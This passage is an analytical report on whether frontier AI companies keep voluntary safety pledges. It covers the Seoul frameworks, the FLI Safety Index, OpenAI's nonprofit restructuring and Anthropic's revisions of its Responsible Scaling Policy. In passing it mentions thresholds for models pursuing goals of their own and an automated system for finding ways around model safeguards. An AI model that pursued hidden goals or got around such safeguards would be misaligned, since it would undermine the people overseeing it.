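The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. A believer in norms could argue that the most committed companies signed first. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business practices, in which case those companies largely promised what they were already doing. Nobody scored the companies' conduct before they signed, so these results can't show whether the promises changed it.

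### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the company will evaluate and manage severe risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they also said they would not develop or deploy a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate.

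*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing. Writing such a document takes a company very little effort, so both views imply that all 20 would comply. A defender of the incentive view can reply that nobody penalised the companies that didn't, but anyone can supply this kind of explanation afterwards.

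Companies that did publish could still promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The criteria are deliberately demanding for such a young industry. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more just by copying what others have already written.

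Companies tend to use loose wording where a promise could hurt them most. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for describing how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model. But most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they discussed pausing development. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Companies can also make stronger promises when those promises restrict them less. A company gives up little by promising strict controls at a danger threshold its models are far from reaching. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, came third overall and scored 90 percent for committing to annual external audits, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 percent. But SaferAI, which ran the study, had helped G42 write its framework, and Anthropic and OpenAI lead the overall ranking despite being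 at the frontier.

Some frameworks contain an escape clause, which releases a company from a commitment if competitors do not match it. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Meta set its threshold at models that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a danger that a rival's model already poses may not count. A sincere company that will cooperate only if others do would want such a clause, but so would a company looking for a way out of its commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies tie their standards to those of their rivals, one company lowering its standards lets the others lower theirs.

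xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, offers something close to a dated test. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and it did so without a model card, despite a commitment to share test results. The final framework followed in August, without the thresholds. xAI had also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them fuller versions of its publications. The incentive view predicts this sequence well. xAI could answer that a draft binds nobody, which is a reasonable defence of the missing thresholds but also shows how little the draft had cost it.

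Google DeepMind's revision was less dramatic. The company replaced its example of a dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the pace of AI research, with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the three internal councils responsible for safety decisions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may revise a promise because it has learned something, or may keep strict rules internally while publishing vaguer ones. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether either is true. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally, in February 2026, it did explain its reasons at length. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, giving reasons suggests that the company still felt answerable to the norm.

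### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in six areas, covering 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades into a score on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

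The table compares these scores with the two earlier assessments for the companies that appear in more than one.

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety score (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
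| xAI | did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

The other four companies scored below 1. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Two years after Seoul, Z.ai and Mistral had still not published a framework.

The rankings are similar although the methods differ, which suggests that lasting differences between companies matter. Race incentives alone do not easily explain why Anthropic and xAI, which compete in the same market, rank so far apart. Their staff may hold different norms. The companies may also have different customers, and a company that sells to cautious businesses has more to gain from a good safety record.

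All nine companies received a better grade for sharing information than for preparing to control future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for preparation, which was the highest preparation grade any company received. This again looks like companies doing better on promises that require less sacrifice, but a difference in difficulty could also explain the gap. A company can publish its instructions to a model whenever it likes, but no one yet knows how to control a superintelligence.

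Unlike Wang and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute also compared some policies with what companies did. Its reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had used the model widely before outside testing was complete.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some kind of pledge to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, the most demanding promise in the set. The institute found that all four had weakened or dropped it, with some citing what competitors might do. A reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the changes as a sign that the voluntary system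 had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

A pause could cost any of these companies billions of dollars, so the two views make opposite predictions about this pledge, and the incentive view's prediction was more accurate. This doesn't prove that promises mean nothing. The companies changed their pledges openly instead of waiting to break them, which suggests that being caught in a breach would have hurt them. Some of the pledges were also conditional or vague from the start, so the companies abandoned less than the headlines imply. And the conditional cooperation that Bicchieri describes would have collapsed in the same way if each company feared that the others were about to retreat.

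The index is imperfect evidence of whether companies keep their promises. It gives them credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with the institute's norms more than promise-keeping. The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. For example, it lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented but couldn't check this independently.

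### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

AI companies have been making safety promises for only a few years, so an older industry is a useful comparison. Trade associations tend to impose environmental codes where the public and government think an industry is unsafe or can't be trusted, according to Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes. The American chemical industry's association launched one such code, Responsible Care, in 1989, when the industry had a poor public image. Member companies promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but the association set no penalty for those that didn't.

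Researchers disagreed about what to expect, much as people now do about AI. Some thought membership would make good practice normal, because companies would copy respected peers. Others thought that without sanctions, companies would enjoy the better reputation and skip the work. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) identified collective action problems as a weakness of the programme, several years before anyone tested its effect on a large sample. This satisfies the rule about dates, though it was more a diagnosis than a precise forecast.

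King and Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) by comparing the programme's members with chemical companies that had stayed out, using the toxic emissions that American law requires plants to report. Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002), that the sample covered 1,500 companies and that the analysis accounted for plant size and product type. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Some members disagreed, and Georgia-Pacific, a paper and chemicals company, told the newspaper that it still believed in the programme's goals.

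This design tests how companies behaved and whether their promise changed that behaviour, which the AI assessments do not. King and Lenox could measure conduct because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whatever its owner had promised. They could also compare companies that had made the promise with similar ones that hadn't. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, using whatever those companies chose to publish. A programme could therefore produce high scores in their study without having any effect, and Responsible Care apparently had none on emissions.

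*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) later explained why such programmes fail. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, but each company decides for itself how much effort to make. This leads to three problems. The worst performers may be keenest to join because they have most to gain from a respectable label (adverse selection). Members may relax once they have the label (moral hazard). Companies that stay out can benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free riding).

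Sanctions help with the first two problems. Lenox and Nash compared the programmes of four trade associations in 2003 and found that the threat of expulsion helped keep dirtier companies from joining. Free riding is harder for an association to solve, because it can't expel a company that never joined.

One programme is too little evidence to establish how often industries keep such promises. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so they can watch one another more easily than chemical companies can, and their staff speak out. But nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe the way a regulator measures toxic waste, and the reward for moving first is much larger than in chemicals. Neither the 2023 White House commitments nor those made in Seoul came with a penalty or a way to expel a signatory. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord of 2026 could supply some of the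 missing measurements.

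## OpenAI's nonprofit control and Anthropic's pause commitment

A scorecard can show whether a company was keeping a promise on a given date, but not how the promise weakened or whether anyone predicted it would. OpenAI promised that a nonprofit would control it, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too dangerous. Both promises are old enough to trace from their first wording to their latest revision, and people made forecasts about both before the outcome was known.

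### OpenAI's charter and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In April 2018 it published a charter declaring that its primary duty was to humanity. The charter also said that if a rival came close to building AGI, shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that this would typically apply once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

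In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts safety to overtake a rival only if it would mind the rival winning. A company that meant the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival, so the rival could take full safety precautions. But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is careful, shares its values and is close to success. It has never announced that a rival qualifies, and an outsider would struggle to show that it should have done so.

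In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors had to accept that OpenAI's charter came before their profits. OpenAI also capped their returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

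Sam Altman told an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important. Five months later, four of the six directors fired him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

The staff and Microsoft prevailed over the board despite its legal power, but it is less clear that profit defeated safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, a director who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. The staff had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employee shares.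 But the board never gave them a detailed account of what Altman had done wrong, so they had little reason to side with it on principle.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for long-term safety research was also weaker than people remember. In July 2023 the company offered 20 percent of the computing power it had secured "to date", spread over four years. Its total was growing fast, so that amount would soon have been a small share, even if the researchers had received all of it. OpenAI dissolved the research team in May 2024, less than a year after making the promise.

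### What the attorneys general secured

In July 2024, proponents of the selection argument wrote that structures like OpenAI's had survived only because they hadn't yet got in the way of profit. They suggested that OpenAI might soon drop what was left of its own. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed something very close to this. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would give up control in return for shares and run charitable projects. OpenAI explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by the end of the year.

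A charity can't simply give away what it owns, however. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charitable assets. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on terms that included these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
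- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require precautions and stop the release of a model. Its chair does not sit on the company's board.

OpenAI removed the caps on profit. The foundation gave up its claim on everything above them and received about 26 percent of the company, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the caps would have let investors take $1 trillion in total. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would have received nothing under the old terms and would receive $260 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $5 trillion, the foundation would have received $4 trillion under the old terms and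 would receive $1.3 trillion under the new ones. The caps were meant for the case where AGI makes one company extremely rich, and in that case the foundation gave up most of its claim.

The foundation's stake also shrinks when the company sells new shares. The $110 billion investment that OpenAI announced in February 2026, which valued the company at $730 billion before the new money, would reduce a 26 percent stake to about 23 percent unless the foundation bought some of the shares. Its right to appoint directors doesn't shrink in the same way. A greater weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves.

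The July 2024 forecast was right about what OpenAI would attempt and about the profit cap. But its proponents were partly wrong to argue that corporate structure could not enforce the public's wishes. Because OpenAI's founders had made it a charity, two elected officials had power over it that they wouldn't have had over an ordinary company.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping people make biological weapons, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Higher levels required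 stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them. No official had to approve changes to this promise.

The policy set out how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning early enough that effective compute could grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. If the warning came before the protections were ready, training would stop. If a model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected the requirements to be "difficult,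 binding constraints" that might apply within a year or two.

Anthropic could imagine loosening these rules substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and, as far as possible, publish its reasons. Competition from an ordinary rival would not justify loosening the rules. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic refused to use other companies' models as the baseline, because that could start a race to the bottom. Even if a rival's model posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one too.

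Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to a British government proposal, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

### How the escape clause grew

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in a footnote to the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the footnote, it might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

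An ordinary careless rival could therefore release Anthropic from its promise, by the kind of reasoning Anthropic had rejected a year earlier. Anthropic's list of the eleven most notable changes in the new version didn't include this one. Many people who later felt misled had probably never read the footnote.

Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy. It could continue training once its level 3 security was in place, even if its protections against misuse were not. It dropped the requirement for a sixfold safety margin, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support one. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses in the first year, including a round of tests that was three days late and tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It dealt with the late tests by extending the interval from three months to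 six. These lapses were small, and few companies would have published them.

Anthropic made two more changes shortly before level 3 first applied to a model, in May 2025. In March, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Six weeks later, it stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees capable of stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but the timing supports critics who say that Anthropic changed the requirements when they became inconvenient. The May version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

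### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | What a rival's conduct could change |
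|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever protections fell behind its models | Rules could loosen in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | When required security was missing and temporary measures would not do | Safeguards could fall if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only for extremely capable models, and only if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe | Delay depends on rivals from the start |

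The delays in version 3.0 apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model similarly uses its lead for safety. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

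Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, and channels for staff to report breaches. It still promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. It also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The roadmap lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

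Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund analysed the changes for the research centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though the opinions are their own. They point out that strong protection against theft by states had moved from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations. They also write that under the previous version, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

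The two approaches might often give the same result if companies knew what the others were doing, but they differ when companies are unsure, as they usually are. Suppose every company would prefer joint restraint to a race, as in a stag hunt. If they all start with restraint and relax it only when they see a rival racing, restraint may last. If they all race until they have strong evidence that the others are safe, each may wait for another to slow down first. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold.

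Pre-set thresholds could also have served as an alarm. Chris Painter of METR worried that danger might now increase slowly, with no single moment that prompts people to react.

### The reasons for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that meeting level 3 had been manageable. The company was therefore trying to avoid a conflict that it expected but did not yet face.

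Anthropic had also found the thresholds much harder to apply than it had assumed. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. This uncertainty helps explain why a pause might not have persuaded anyone else to stop. It is a weaker reason for giving up the promise, since Anthropic had responded to the same uncertainty in 2025 by applying the level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

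Anthropic had hoped that governments would recognise the danger by the time its models needed protections that no company could provide alone. It writes that government policy had instead shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that US federal discussions about safety had made little progress. It cites the think tank RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels in its own policy to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

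Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change in a personal capacity. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without a pause that could last for years, or restrictions with much the same effect. He argues that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors, some of which would treat the pause as an opportunity.

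Karnofsky also thinks the old rules distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been ruinously expensive, so staff had a reason to find that it hadn't. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and he thinks the level 3 safeguards show that such goals work. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to stop people from tricking models into helping with biological weapons, and he doubts they would have without the policy.

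His point about distorted judgement is strong, but it applies to any rule with expensive consequences. Anthropic could have kept the consequences and asked outsiders to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for extremely capable models, and only if Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

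Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, accuses Anthropic of breaking a promise that its staff had encouraged people to rely on. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collected much of the argument in April 2026. In it, Habryka reports that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". He recalls some of them saying they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

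Habryka's best written evidence is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger. When somebody complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger quoted the promise from its second page and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". He now says he was defending only the clarity of the conditions, not claiming that they would never change. This is a fair reading of the literal question he was answering, but someone who reads that a company "commits to pausing" will naturally assume that it can't cancel the commitment when the time comes to pause.

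Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts much of the criticism. He thinks the new policy is better, but says the original text and many employees made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He wrote that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. So Anthropic was still publishing the words "public commitment" in May 2025 while some employees were discussing a replacement. Those discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided to change the policy, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only shortly before it took effect.

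Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies, and that METR's introduction to the idea had recommended an escape clause. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself had been consistent. Karnofsky concedes that the first policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

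Much of this dispute is about what a company promises when it publishes a rule. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy, and it followed its own procedure, which required the board's approval. Nobody in the dispute has identified a model that Anthropic trained while the policy in force required a pause. In this narrow sense, it kept its word. But in 2023 it had told readers to expect mostly "incremental" updates, such as a new safety level or different tests, and removing the central commitment was not incremental. People who trusted Anthropic to keep the rule in place, and not only to obey it while it lasted, have a reasonable complaint.

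Some of them had heard similar assurances before. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, recalls employees telling him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After the company did push it, he heard that its scaling policy was the reason to trust it. Habryka concedes that most evidence for the earlier assurance is private, so outsiders can't check it as they can the policy.

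Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks that having made the promise was enough reason for Anthropic to keep it. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. Both want the company to lose some trust as a result. Mowshowitz prefers an open change to a quiet breach later, but he wants Anthropic to describe its plans as intentions from now on and stop using the word "commitment".

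Williams and Freund also had mixed views. They disliked the update at first, mainly because losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but became more positive after studying the reports and the roadmap. They argued that honouring the commitment would have meant falling behind, and that keeping it but using the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for understating the risk it added, so they preferred an honest withdrawal. They also thought less was lost because they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

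They still found the new version too weak in places. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any release above a certain level of capability. Neither would have burdened the company much. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

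### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the latest version found, 3.4, is dated 8 July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that Anthropic could still pause whenever it chose. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when none of its specific promises applies. Outsiders can learn something about Anthropic's intentions from this statement, but nothing the company does could breach it, because Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against one.

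Other changes have strengthened some checks on Anthropic and weakened others. Since late April, the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. This gives some power to people with no financial stake in the company. In July, however, Anthropic stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to completely unredacted reports. It now guarantees access to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

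The threshold for AI that automates AI research has moved furthest. Under the second version, a model crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold two weeks later. Under version 3.4, a model must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must be the likely cause of a dramatic acceleration in overall progress. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on much the same subject anyway.

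Anthropic has met some of its roadmap goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal was for the system to match the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic also plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The goals it has met support Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get work done, but they can't show what the company would do about a goal that required it to stop.

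### How the forecasts turned out

The table compares forecasts and expectations from both sides with what had happened by December 2026.

| Who made it | Forecast or expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proponents of the selection argument, July 2024 | Companies will discard scaling policies once they become inconvenient | Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, but kept its existing safeguards |
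| Proponents of the selection argument, July 2024 | OpenAI may drop what is left of its safety structure | OpenAI tried; the profit cap went and nonprofit control stayed |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Demanding requirements may apply within a year or two | Level 3 safeguards applied after 20 months |
| Evan Hubinger, before version 3.0 | There is a substantial chance that the policy will force a pause | It never did |
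| Anthropic, 2023 | Governments will see the danger by the time the higher levels matter | Anthropic says that they had not |

The first forecast deserves most of the credit it has received. Nineteen months after proponents made it, Anthropic, widely considered the most careful company, abandoned its pause commitment, the most expensive part of its policy. Proponents had also doubted that public pressure would enforce such policies, and Anthropic held a record share sale nine months after version 3.0. But "discard" is too strong a word for what happened to the rest of the policy, because Anthropic continued to pay for its level 3 protections and took on new duties to publish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, says that he was right to call the policy "empty". He was right about the pause, but the word poorly describes safeguards that occupied several departments.

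Defenders were good at predicting what the policy would make Anthropic build but bad at predicting what it would make Anthropic give up. Habryka set up a prediction market on Hubinger's forecast of a pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was about zero. Anthropic also counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The timing suggests that Anthropic's policy influenced them, though pressure from regulators could have had the same effect.

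The July 2024 argument was less successful on law. Its proponents recommended paying much less attention to scaling policies and expected that turning them into law would produce worse rules than starting afresh. Williams and Freund find that these policies became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, so anyone who ignored them in 2024 would have missed the source of much of the law that followed. This doesn't settle whether legislators would have written better laws by starting afresh. Karnofsky concedes that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Basing laws on company policies may have kept them modest, as the proponents feared, but the political climate that Anthropic describes may also have done so.

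A cautious company might have written version 3.0 as readily as a greedy one. If Anthropic is safer than its rivals, and if stopping would only hand them the lead, then giving up the promise to pause could reduce the danger to everyone. Much depends on how much risk one more company adds, as it does with the excuse that any rival would do the same. Suppose three rivals each bring an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 27 percent. If Anthropic joins them with the same risk, the total rises to about 34 percent. To bring the total below 27 percent, Anthropic would have to cut each rival's risk from 10 percent to below about 6.8 percent through its research, its example or its influence on the law. If its own risk were only 5 percent, it would have to cut each rival's to below about 8.5 percent. Anthropic has not published an estimate of this kind.

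Anthropic's other choices are mixed evidence of its motives. It promised to publish reports admitting that its products pose a significant risk to the world, which a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to do. But it didn't accept the easy commitments that Williams and Freund suggested or campaign harder for binding rules, as a company driven mainly by caution probably would have. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits caution better, but the promise requires nothing of Anthropic until the conditions are met, and Anthropic decides when they are.

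Caution and profit don't always conflict. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose in November when the company announced a delay for safety reasons. Only a pause that clearly hurts the company would show whether it acted out of caution or for profit. Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

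## Decisions that cost a company revenue or time

If the selection argument is right, a frontier company that keeps giving up money for safety should lose its backers and fall behind. Five decisions in 2026 look like evidence against that argument. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, withheld its Mythos Preview model from general sale, and delayed training its next model. OpenAI paused training after a security incident and scrapped a model it was about to launch.

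Many people in the industry would not have predicted these decisions. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition which accepted that no company could realistically slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the petition but also reports that OpenAI had paused its own training, so a company can evidently stop for a while. To learn anything about the company's motives, an observer has to know what it lost by stopping and what it got in return.

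### Costly signals

Any company can say that it cares about safety, so saying it proves little. A costly signal is an act that shows an intention or ability because someone without that trait would find the act too expensive or difficult. The economist Michael Spence gave the classic example in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). A degree can show an employer that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers would find the course too hard to finish.

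Suppose a safety measure costs a company c and brings it a reward r, such as new customers, eager recruits or a higher share price. A company interested only in profit will take the measure if r is greater than c. A cautious company also values the reduction in risk, by an amount v, so it will take the measure if r + v is greater than c. If r is 3 and v is 4, both companies will accept a cost of 2, only the cautious one will accept a cost of 5, and neither will accept a cost of 8. Taking the measure therefore shows caution only if the measure costs more than it brings in. Both c and r should be the amounts the company expected when it decided, since the actual amounts may have been different.

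Rivals can learn from a signal too. In the stag hunt with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, a company does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose OpenAI thinks Anthropic is 40 percent likely to hold back, and Anthropic then accepts a delay. If 60 percent of companies that would hold back would accept such a delay, but only 20 percent of companies that would race, OpenAI should raise its estimate to 67 percent and hold back as well. If the delay is so minor that 50 percent of companies that would race would accept it, the estimate rises only to 44 percent, and OpenAI should keep racing.

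In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes losses an actor takes immediately from penalties it would face only if it broke its word. Anthropic's promise to pause relied on such a penalty, which the company limited by withdrawing the promise openly. But a company that has kept a model off the market for two months has already lost two months of sales.

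### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The contract at stake, which Anthropic announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $50 million per half-year. That was small compared with the $16.28 billion the company took in during the first half of 2026. The "supply chain risk" label threatened far more revenue, because many large businesses do some work for the military and would have to give up Anthropic's products.

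Anthropic knew the consequences in advance. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that the department had already threatened to apply the label, and he refused anyway. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a dispute with the government was likely to alarm investors.

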